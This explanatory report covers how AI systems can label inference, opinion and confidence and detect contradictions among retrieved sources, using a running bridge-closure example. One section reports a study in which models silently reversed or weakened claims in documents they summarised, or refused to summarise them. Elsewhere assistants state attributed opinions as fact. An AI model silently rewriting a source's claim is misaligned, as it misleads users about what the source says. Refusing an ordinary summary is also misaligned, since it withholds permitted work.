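Deleting claims separately can break a chain of reasoning by removing a step that a later step depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method, "coherent factuality", that maps which claims follow from which and keeps only sets that still make sense together. The method needs an accurate map, which may not be available in practice.

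The guarantee also fails when new questions or answers differ from the calibration set. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models. Accuracy could then fall below the target, especially on maths. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought accuracy back up, but the filter then returned many more empty answers. They also found that small models trained to recognise entailment scored claims about as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

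Goo and colleagues found the same weakness in a related method that flags unsupported citations. They calibrated it to catch 90% of them, using passages that were easy to recognise as irrelevant. When the cited passage was about the right topic but didn't support the claim, the method caught only 37%.

An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much this matters for questions that may need several rounds of searching, testing two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 49% to 90% of the filtered answers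 were empty.

The problem is clearest in GPT-4o-mini's answers to the Google questions. The filter met its 95% target, but it left text in only 9.7% of the answers. Of those, 72% were fully supported, so a user who received an answer was much less likely to get a fully supported one than the target suggested.

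## Marking inference, opinion and speculation

Filters that delete every doubtful claim can leave a user with very little to read. A system can instead keep an interpretation and label it as one. If it labels "The bridge closed because of the cracks" as an inference, the Millbrook user gets the most likely answer and can see that no source states it. This helps only if the system attaches the right label and the user notices it.

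### Source, kind and confidence

A label can show where a claim comes from, what kind of claim it is, and how confident the system is that it is true. People often treat one of these as a sign of another. They may take a link as proof that a claim is certain, or assume that a sentence without "probably" came from a source.

One sentence about the bridge can need all three:

> The council notice states that the bridge closed after an inspection found cracks. It gives no explicit reason for the closure, but the cracks were very probably the cause.

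The opening words name the source. "So" and the final clause mark the inference. Without the final clause, a reader could think the council had given the reason. "Very probably" shows that the inference is likely but not settled.

Knowing one of the three doesn't tell the reader the other two:

| Claim | Source | Kind | Confidence that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 5 March. | Newspaper | Documented | Doubtful, since the council gives 3 March |
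| The bridge closed because of the cracks. | Council notice, indirectly | Inference | High |
| Residents blame lorries. | Newspaper | Documented report of a belief | High, but only about what residents believe |
| Corrosion may have caused the cracks. | Engineer's report, indirectly | Speculation | Low |
| The council should have inspected the bridge sooner. | None | Opinion | Depends on values as well as evidence |

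A documented claim can therefore be more doubtful than an inference. The system also has to hedge the right part of the sentence. "Residents may blame lorries" casts doubt on the newspaper's report that they do, when the uncertainty is about whether lorries are to blame.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, sets out separate duties for AI assistants. An assistant should give sources for its key claims, distinguish facts from opinions and attribute the opinions, convey how certain each statement is, and make clear when it adds a judgement of its own.

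### How intelligence analysts separate them

US intelligence agencies have had written standards for this kind of labelling since 2007. Their analysts must draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and officials who act on those conclusions need to know how much of a report is evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

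ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, including their age, access to the information and possible bias.

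ICD 203 separates two kinds of uncertainty: likelihood, which is how probable an event is, and confidence, which is how strong the basis for the judgment is. An analyst could judge that an event has a 50% chance of happening and have high confidence in that judgment because the evidence is good. To prevent confusion, a report must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

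The directive also fixes what the words for likelihood mean, with two interchangeable sets of terms:

| One set of terms | The other set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
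| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst who followed these rules for the Millbrook bridge might write:

| Part of the analysis | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source information | The council notice reports that an inspection found cracks in two bearings and that the bridge then closed. |
| Source quality | The notice is official but gives no explicit reason for the closure. |
| Assumption | The notice does not omit another reason, such as planned works. |
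| Judgment, with likelihood | The bridge very likely closed because of the cracks. |
| Confidence | Confidence in this judgment is moderate because it depends on the wording of one notice. |
| What would change the judgment | A record of works planned for 3 March would make it less likely. |

This is clear, but few people would want six sentences for every inference in a chatbot's answer. Under the directive, only major judgments need this treatment, which seems a sensible limit for AI systems too.

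ICD 203 tells analysts to make difficult judgments and show the basis for them, rather than avoid them just to reduce the risk of being wrong. On this point, it is almost the opposite of a facts-only instruction.

The scale defines "very likely", but it can't make judgments accurate. If a system uses the phrase for 100 claims, between 80 and 95 should be true, and someone has to check whether they are. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports and surveys thousands of analysts and managers every year. A chatbot can use the same vocabulary without any such checking.

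### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies have looser rules. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence and clarify uncertainty when needed. On sensitive topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. It should also avoid "false neutrality" and excessive qualifications when a question has a clear answer.

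Explicit instructions can override these defaults. In one of the document's examples, a developer doesn't want users to know that a bot called Fred runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. That reply comes from the developer's instruction, so it doesn't show what the model could have answered. OpenAI notes that misleading people this way may still break its usage policies.

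That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its confidence and reasoning. It treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule for sincere statements, but not for role-play or persuasive essays that a user has requested. OpenAI's equivalent document gives developers more room to change the default.

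Both companies largely let the model decide which sentences need a caveat. Neither document has defined categories and a fixed scale, as ICD 203 does. The documents also state aims rather than measured results. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems.

### Choosing the label

The simplest way to label an answer is to ask the model that writes it to add the labels, as the "Reality Filter" does. But labelling a sentence "[Inference]" is also a claim, that no source states it, and the model can be wrong about that for the same reasons it can be wrong about the bridge. If it has confused what residents believe with what the engineer found, it may write "Lorries caused the cracks" and mark the sentence as documented.

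When an answer marks some sentences as inference, readers may check those and trust the rest, so an unmarked guess may get less scrutiny than it would in an answer with no labels.

#### Rules over evidence records

Software can also assign labels by applying rules to a record of the evidence for each claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. Each record links a claim to its evidence, gives the version of the source, and shows whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. A rule could then mark a claim as documented only if its record contains a supporting passage.

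The format also requires the system to record when a measurement is missing and why, and forbids substituting zero or a default score. If the engineer's report failed to open, for example, the record should give that as the reason, because "no evidence found" would suggest that the system had searched the report.

Confidence has two entries. Declared confidence is what the system states, and grounded confidence is a score calculated from the evidence. When both are available, the record includes the difference:

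gap = declared confidence − grounded confidence

If a system declared 0.9 confidence that lorries caused the cracks, but the evidence justified only 0.2 (the grounded score), the gap of 0.7 would be a reason to change the wording or add a warning. The gap is only as accurate as the grounded score, which has to come from an imperfect method of judging evidence.

Ozturk and Aydiner belong to the organisation that develops the system they tested, and to their credit they report several failures. One test checked whether their two methods could distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't address it. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and they had set a minimum of 0.65 in advance. Both methods scored 0.008.

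A score that low means the methods nearly always ranked the examples in the wrong order. One of them compared words, which may explain its score, because a passage that contradicts a claim often shares most of its words. For example, "The bridge closed on 3 March" contradicts "The bridge closed on 5 March" but differs by only one character, while a passage that doesn't address the claim may share no words with it. A word-matching method could easily treat the contradiction as support.

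In another failure, the software that packed documents into the model's input cut out the text containing the right answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. After a repair, the software kept that text in all 221. Before the repair, a label such as "not in the sources" could have been false even if the model had read its input perfectly.

Their best-looking result, 137 correct out of 150, is for sorting questions into subject areas, not for judging evidence. They have proposed an evaluation in which people would check whether the evidence supports each claim, but have not yet run it. The format makes labels easier to inspect, but there is little evidence so far that the labels would be right.

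A record can also cite a passage that supports a claim but isn't where the model got it. The model may have written the claim from parametric knowledge and attached the passage afterwards. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations didn't reflect what the model had relied on. A supporting passage is enough for a reader who wants to check a sentence, but a developer who expects the answer to change when the document changes needs to know that the model used it. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether the model used the source by altering it in five cases, a very small sample, and the answer matched the altered source every time.

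#### A second model

A developer can have a second model assign the labels, using the draft and its sources. The second model didn't write the draft, so it has no earlier reasoning that could bias its labels, but it may have learned the same errors from similar training text. It could also mark many documented claims as unsupported, since the judges in the test by Leung and colleagues often rejected sound citations.

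These methods suit different parts of a label. Ordinary software can reliably record which document a quotation came from. A model or a person has to judge whether writing "because" goes beyond a source that says "after". A confidence figure has to be compared with how often similar claims have been right.

### How often AI assistants blur opinion and fact

The largest test of this on news questions is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that they had collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of these, 2,709 were answers to a shared set of 30 questions.

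Of those 2,709 answers, a widely quoted 45% had at least one significant problem. Only 6% had a significant problem with making clear "what is someone's opinion and what is fact". Most of the 45% comes from other criteria, especially sourcing, where 31% of answers had a significant problem, such as no links or links that didn't support the claim.

The detailed counts add some nuance:

| Assistant | Answers | Significant problem with opinion and fact | Minor problem |
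|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 51 (7.5%) | 131 (19.3%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 40 (5.9%) | 100 (14.8%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 41 (6.1%) | 122 (18.1%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 44 (6.5%) | 121 (17.8%) |
| All | 2,709 | 176 (6.5%) | 474 (17.5%) |

About a quarter of the answers blurred opinion and fact at least slightly, but only about one in fifteen did so in a way that could seriously mislead. Gemini did far worse than the other assistants on sourcing, but no worse at distinguishing opinion from fact.

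The most common error was leaving out who had made a claim. Copilot stated as fact a Czech politician's view, given in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. It also repeated the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs, even though several economists had disputed that explanation. Gemini made a different error by listing the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, when SVT had only reported the criticism.

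The 6% figure probably understates the problem for contested subjects, because some of the 30 questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, involved hardly any opinion to misreport. The rate ranged from 1% to 17% between broadcasters, but each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and some of the variation may reflect how strictly its journalists applied the criteria.

The raters were skilled but not neutral. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer, but they worked for organisations whose articles the assistants use and which want AI companies to change their practices. They rated no answers written by people, so the study can't show whether a journalist working quickly would do better. The assistants tested are now old, and nobody had told them to give only facts or to label their claims.

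The assistants also rarely admitted ignorance. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC journalist complained that one answer offered an explanation when it should have said that nobody knew. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", without attributing this judgement to anyone.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a newer benchmark. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff rated the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some gave outdated information as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country.

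Those answers omit "in England" or "until last year", words that limit what the claim covers. A hedge such as "I think" wouldn't supply that limit. Full Fact also found that models attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Its transparency criterion combines uncertainty, sources, limitations and the difference between fact and opinion, so a single score couldn't show which of these a chatbot gets wrong.

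### Recognising a belief

To label "Residents blame lorries" correctly, a system has to recognise that the sentence reports a belief, and that residents can hold that belief even if it is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief in the Machine* with 13,000 questions, built from 500 true statements and an altered, false version of each.

Some questions asked whether a statement was true, and others asked only whether someone believed it. For example, a user writes, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", and then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o replied that the answer was impossible to determine. Across 15 models, accuracy on such questions was 92.1% when the user's belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes", accuracy was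 80.7%.

A later version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the fact instead. When the beliefs were other people's, accuracy dropped by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

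The improvement with other people's beliefs matters more for most labelling, because sources contain many sentences like "Residents blame lorries". If the Millbrook user wrote, "I think lorries caused the cracks. Set out my view and the engineer's," a model might still correct the user's view instead of reporting it.

The test is somewhat artificial because people rarely ask a chatbot what they themselves believe, and a correction may be more useful than a bare "yes". It also measures only whether models recognise beliefs that users state, so a model could pass and still present its own guesses as facts.

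### Adding a note or changing the claim

A model that disagrees with a document can report it accurately and note its disagreement separately, so the reader can tell the document's claim from the model's view. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often change the claim instead.

They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each about 264 words long and presented as the findings of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except for the main claim. In one, the claim agreed with what models generally treat as true, and in the other it conflicted. The researchers asked 22 models and training versions to summarise the documents, then calculated:

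FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeing documents (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting documents (%)

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Failures included weakening "confirmed" to "claims", inserting a word such as "falsely", refusing, and reversing the claim without indicating the change. If the Millbrook system treated lorries as harmless, an unmarked reversal would be "Residents say lorries are not to blame".

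Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models generally had wider gaps than smaller ones in the same family. On political, moral and other unsettled questions, at least 86.6% of the summaries were faithful, so the problem arises mainly when a model has a firm view of the facts.

The type of failure matters more to a reader than the size of the gap. For an open model called Tulu-3 70B, the researchers compared two stages of training on conflicting documents about health, science and social bias:

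| Summary of the conflicting document | After training on example answers (%) | After further training on preferred answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9 | 36.3 |
| Hedged | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Silently reversed | 6.2 | 46.9 |

The later stage trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that these pairs teach models to avoid repeating harmful claims, even when the task is to report what a document contains. Silent reversals, which give the reader no warning, rose more than sevenfold, while visible hedges hardly increased.

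Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with faithful summaries of 66.7% of the conflicting documents. Most of its failures were visible to the reader. On the safety-related documents, it reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time and refused 46.6% of the time, which withholds the content but lets the reader know it is being withheld. Gemma-3 27B came closest to the ideal of a faithful summary plus a separate disclaimer, which it produced in 24.4% of cases.

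Asking models to reason before summarising often made matters worse. Llama-3.1 70B's gap between agreeing and conflicting documents grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet faithfully summarised only 10.3% of conflicting documents and 42.4% of agreeing ones, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. That suspicion had some basis, since the researchers had made the documents up, but Claude should have put it in a note after the summary.

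The experiment tested only summaries, with one attempt per document, and its false claims were made to look unusually credible. Ordinary council notices would trigger much less of this behaviour. But instructions to report faithfully didn't solve the problem, so a facts-only instruction probably wouldn't either. It could make the problem worse if a model treated "facts only" as permission to correct the source.

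### Whether readers use the labels

Accurate labels help only people who read them, and many users may not. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. It also cites a US survey in which only 24% of people who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

The way an AI system expresses uncertainty can change how much people rely on its answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects,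 which were not statistically significant.

Based on that research, Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges to developers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their own users. One obvious risk is that people reject correct answers because the system hedged them. Hedging everything also doesn't help readers choose what to check. The hedges in the experiment expressed only confidence, so the result doesn't show whether readers would understand "[Inference]" or treat it differently from "[Speculation]".

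Readers can miss a small "unverified" tag when the rest of the answer looks authoritative. Broadcasters in the EBU study complained about confident, article-like prose and long lists of links that looked like thorough research. In one answer, Perplexity listed 19 links and referred to three. Wording inside the sentence, such as "the notice gives no reason, but", is harder to skip than a tag and stays with the claim when someone copies it into an email.

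## Finding contradictions among retrieved sources

A system that follows the rule "state only what the sources say" can still have more than one possible answer. The council gives the Millbrook closure date as 3 March, and the newspaper gives it as 5 March. Both dates are documented, and the rule does not determine which one the system should use.

Ordinary claim checking can miss contradictions among sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, point out that tools such as FActScore treat all the documents as one body of evidence and accept a claim if any document supports it. If one document gives the date of an event as 3 March and another gives 5 March, an answer with either date would pass, and so would an answer that gave one date in its first paragraph and the other in its last. To find the conflict, software has to keep checking the other documents after it finds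 one that supports the claim.

### Differences that only look like contradictions

Two claims contradict each other if they can't both be true. Many differences between sources aren't contradictions, because the claims are about different times or different things, or use the same word in different senses.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 questions with about nine web search results for each. Expert annotators classified how the results for each question were related, and the researchers defined a suitable response to each type:

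| Relation between results | Questions | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" for the Titanic's departure | Give the answer plainly |
| Complementary | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise the disagreement neutrally |
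| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Prefer the newest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | A wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the wrong source |

The researchers count 65% of the questions as conflicting, but that includes the complementary ones, where every result can be true. Without those, the figure is 40%. They also picked questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so neither figure measures how often an ordinary search returns conflicting results.

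Some apparent contradictions disappear when the system reads more of the text. Search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. In the full articles, these dates referred to different things, such as separate company divisions and the first cars. Sources can also seem to disagree because they define a term differently. For example, the world's biggest airport is in Saudi Arabia by land area and in Atlanta by passenger numbers.

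Because "the bridge closed" can describe a partial or a full closure, the two Millbrook dates could reflect an error or two separate events. If the council closed the bridge once, to all traffic, at least one date is wrong. But the council may have closed it to lorries on 3 March and to everyone on 5 March, in which case both documents are right.

A system that treats the conflicting dates as an error could leave out a real event, while one that treats them as a two-stage closure would add a lorry ban that no document mentions. Reconciling the dates is an inference, so a strict facts-only answer should leave them unreconciled unless a document shows which vehicles each closure covered.

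### Comparing the documents

Software can look for conflicts in four steps:

1. It extracts claims from each document, keeping any dates, places and other limits.
2. It matches claims about the same thing. "The bridge" in the newspaper must be the road bridge and not, say, a railway bridge nearby. If an article from 6 March has "yesterday", the software converts that to 5 March.
3. It compares the matched claims and decides whether both can be true.
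4. It classifies any difference, for example as an update, a difference of scope or an unexplained contradiction.

For Millbrook, the first two steps would produce this record:

| Detail | Council notice | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Millbrook road bridge | Millbrook road bridge |
| Event | Closure | Closure |
| Traffic affected | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date | 3 March | 5 March |

The software should classify this difference as unexplained because of the third row. Without that row, the dates would look like a plain contradiction.

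Comparing every pair of n documents takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five documents and 190 for twenty. Comparing individual claims takes far more, since five documents with ten claims each have 1,000 pairs of claims from different documents. Matching the claims first rules out most of these pairs.

Checking documents in pairs can also miss a contradiction among three. For example, one might state that a bridge closed the day after its inspection, another that the inspection was on 1 March, and a third that the closure was on 3 March. Any two of these statements can be true, but not all three.

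ConflictScore starts from the answer instead. A language model labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim in the answer, so six claims and five documents need 30 checks. This costs less, but it can't find conflicts about anything the answer leaves out. One of its two scores is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other averages this ratio over all the claims:

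contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For "The bridge closed on 3 March", the ratio is 1/2.

On 2,293 test cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real according to the test's labels. More than half of the cases come from datasets whose makers altered passages to create conflicts, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. However, the researchers reviewed 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

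Liu and colleagues also had three models answer 100 contested questions from conflicting documents. About half the claims in the answers had documents both for and against them. Prompts asking for balance hardly helped. The strongest prompt lowered the share of such claims from 51.3% to 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it from 53.9% to 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

### ConflictRAG's two stages

A language model can compare documents fairly accurately, but using one for every pair is slow and expensive. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that uses a cheaper method first and a language model only for doubtful pairs.

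In the first stage, software combines each document with the user's question and converts the result into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. For two documents with embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ, it builds a longer list:

f = [ eᵢ ; eⱼ ; |eᵢ − eⱼ| ; eᵢ ⊙ eⱼ ]

The third part contains the differences between the two embeddings at each position, and the fourth contains the products of the embeddings at each position. One small neural network uses these 1,536 numbers to estimate whether the documents conflict. Another classifies the pair as a factual conflict, a temporal conflict, a conflict of opinion or no conflict.

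If the first network's confidence is below 0.7, the pair goes to the second stage, where a language model reads both documents. The researchers compared this with using either stage alone:

| Method | Accuracy | Time | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | 2.34 s | $0.068 |
| First stage only | 89.2% | 0.12 s | $0 |
| Both stages | 90.8% | 0.85 s | $0.026 |

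The second stage recovered only 1.6 of the 5.9 points of accuracy lost by using the small network. Presumably the small network assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers, so the language model never received them.

The test used 500 questions, and GPT-4o inserted conflicts into the documents for 375 of them. The system missed about one conflict in seven. It identified the type of conflict correctly 74% of the time and did worst on opinions. Its F1 score for detecting conflicts was 88.7% on this test and 83.4% on another set of questions with natural ambiguities.

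If the system misidentifies the type of conflict, it handles the conflict the wrong way. It prefers the newest document for temporal conflicts, presents every view for conflicts of opinion, and ranks the sources for factual conflicts. If it classified the conflict over the Millbrook dates as temporal, it would choose the newer document, although a newer document can easily be wrong about an earlier event.

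Finding conflicts improved the final answers. ConflictRAG got 71.4% right on this test, compared with 53.4% for ordinary retrieval and 65.3% for a single prompt asking the model to find and resolve conflicts itself. GPT-4o judged the answers, and Wang and colleagues estimate that its bias toward ConflictRAG's format accounts for up to 2.5 points. They ran most of the tests with GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might gain less from ConflictRAG.

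### Separate scores for meaning and fact

Ordinary embeddings, like word matching, can miss the conflict between the two closure dates because they place such similar sentences close together. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes Transparent Conflict Resolution, a method that trains two encoders (programs that produce embeddings), one for meaning and one for fact.

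The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4o to create a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated statement for each. Let p, c and u measure how close each of these three is to the original, where each value is e raised to a scaled similarity. Training aims to bring these ratios close to 1:

Meaning encoder: (p + c) / (p + c + u)

Fact encoder: p / (p + c + u)

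The meaning encoder keeps a contradictory statement close to the original, while the fact encoder moves it away. A high meaning score with a low fact score indicates a conflict. A third score estimates whether the model can answer the question from its parametric knowledge. The system feeds all three scores into the model as extra input to guide its answer.

The method detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3%, compared with 79.1% for the best competing method and 71.2% for prompting alone. But the training and test sentences came from the same kind of database facts, so the result may not hold for newspaper prose.

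The design also seems odd for many questions. Ye and colleagues describe the system as comparing the retrieved text with the user's question, but a question like "When did the bridge close?" contains no date for the text to contradict. Still, the scores correlated fairly well with human judgements on 300 questions (0.69, where 1 is perfect). The method mainly targets conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training, and the researchers do not show that it would resolve a conflict between two documents.

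### When a document contradicts what the model learned

ConflictRAG looks for this kind of conflict by having the model answer twice, once with the documents and once without, and comparing the answers. The comparison was right 81% of the time on 100 samples. If the answers differ, ConflictRAG follows the documents, so an outdated page can override a correct answer.

Ye and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for questions the model seems able to answer. They propose trusting the model's memory when their third score is above 0.7. In that range, models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when the score was below 0.3. Trusting memory may produce more true answers, but an answer from memory has no source, so it would break a strict facts-only rule.

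In April 2026, Li, Chu and colleagues, in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested how a user's opinion, as well as a document's claims, affects models' answers. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school maths, first alone and then with short assertions, some right and some wrong, attributed to a user, a document or both.

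The researchers estimated how much a correct assertion from a document or a user raised the odds of a correct answer. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, documents had more influence than users. The wording was similar for both, so simply attributing a statement to a document tended to make it more persuasive. This preference weakened when the assertions included details from the question.

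Most models were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones. When a model's own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the question set and the source. When its answer was right, it kept it against a wrong assertion only 31% to 41% of the time.

Telling Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge raised its resistance to wrong assertions from 45% to 57%. Telling it to use only the document lowered its resistance, which is a drawback for facts-only prompts that restrict a model to its sources.

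Training on a mixture of right and wrong assertions helped more. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its correct answers, up from 18%. But it also accepted fewer valid corrections, 65% instead of 92%.

These models are now old, and the assertions came without supporting evidence, so a model could judge them only by using information learned in training or by reasoning. A real document might include a date, a method or a named witness that would help.

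### Contradictions within Wikipedia

AI systems often retrieve from Wikipedia, and researchers use it to check systems' answers, but its articles sometimes contradict one another. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there.

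CLAIRE is a system that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against it, using what it finds to guide further searches. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of those were inconsistent. That is a rate of about 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, though the true rate could be higher because CLAIRE may have missed some inconsistencies. A contradiction also doesn't show which article is wrong.

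A Wikipedia table listed a French duke's title as created in 1492, but that was the year he was born, and he received the title in 1515. A fact-checker that found only the table would reject the correct date. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia content contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" in FEVEROUS, a widely used fact-checking dataset, so a checker's verdict on those claims depends on which article it finds.

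The researchers then collected 331 inconsistent facts and sorted them by type:

| Type | Share | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical, off by one | 23.0% | Often a year in a historical article |
| Numerical, larger | 31.7% | Quantities, measurements or percentages |
| Logical | 17.5% | One statement rules out the other |
| Definition | 10.6% | Different meanings of a term |
| Temporal | 7.9% | Dates, durations or the order of events |
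| Named entity | 6.0% | Which person, organisation or place |
| Category or location | 3.3% | Classification or geography |

Many of these errors are small, and CLAIRE sometimes raised false alarms over rounded numbers, people with the same name, and statements about different periods. It also confused beliefs with facts, for instance by treating "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as inconsistent.

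Semnani and colleagues tested automatic detection on a mix of consistent and inconsistent facts. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, had an AUC of 75.1% on the final test, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is harder than ConflictScore's because the system has to search all of Wikipedia for the conflicting passage.

CLAIRE may be more useful as an assistant. In a small trial, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools. The articles were already known to contain several inconsistencies, but the result suggests that people can make good use of a detector that is often wrong.

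### One date, both dates or no answer

Once a system has found a conflict, it can choose a source, report both claims or abstain:

| Output | Answer about Millbrook | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The bridge closed on 3 March. | The date may be wrong, and the user can't see the conflict |
| Report both | The council notice gives 3 March and the newspaper gives 5 March. | A simple mistake may look like a real dispute |
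| Abstain | The sources do not establish the closure date. | The user loses both dates |

The system can also look for a weaker claim that both sources support. "The bridge had closed by 5 March" is true whichever closing date is correct, and may be enough for a driver asking about 6 March.

Abstaining is rarely the best choice when the documents contain useful answers. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) gives models rules about when to abstain, including "Disagreement alone is NOT a reason to abstain." Under those rules, a model should abstain only if the documents don't contain an answer to the question, and should otherwise describe the conflict in its answer.

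When two sources conflict and one is clearly mistaken, an answer should not report both claims. In the study by Cattan and colleagues, one search result gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but another showed that the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. A model that gave both dates as release dates cited a real page for each, but it should have given only 4 April.

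With an ordinary prompt, models in that study responded appropriately to between 59% and 68% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, scored 68%. Its score rose to 77% when it was asked to identify the type of conflict before answering, and to 89% when it was given the correct type. The improvement was largest for conflicting opinions, where its score rose from 36% to 73% and then 88%. With the ordinary prompt, it had often given only one side or strongly favoured one.

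Factual grounding was above 88% for every model and prompt, so a grounding check would have missed most of these failures. The models were mostly able to write a suitable answer but often misclassified the kind of disagreement. For Millbrook, where the kind of disagreement is unknown, the system should report both dates.

### Ranking sources is a judgement

To choose the council's date, a system needs a basis for rating the council as more reliable. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple method in which the developer assigns each type of source a reliability score, and the software multiplies that score by the document's relevance to the question.

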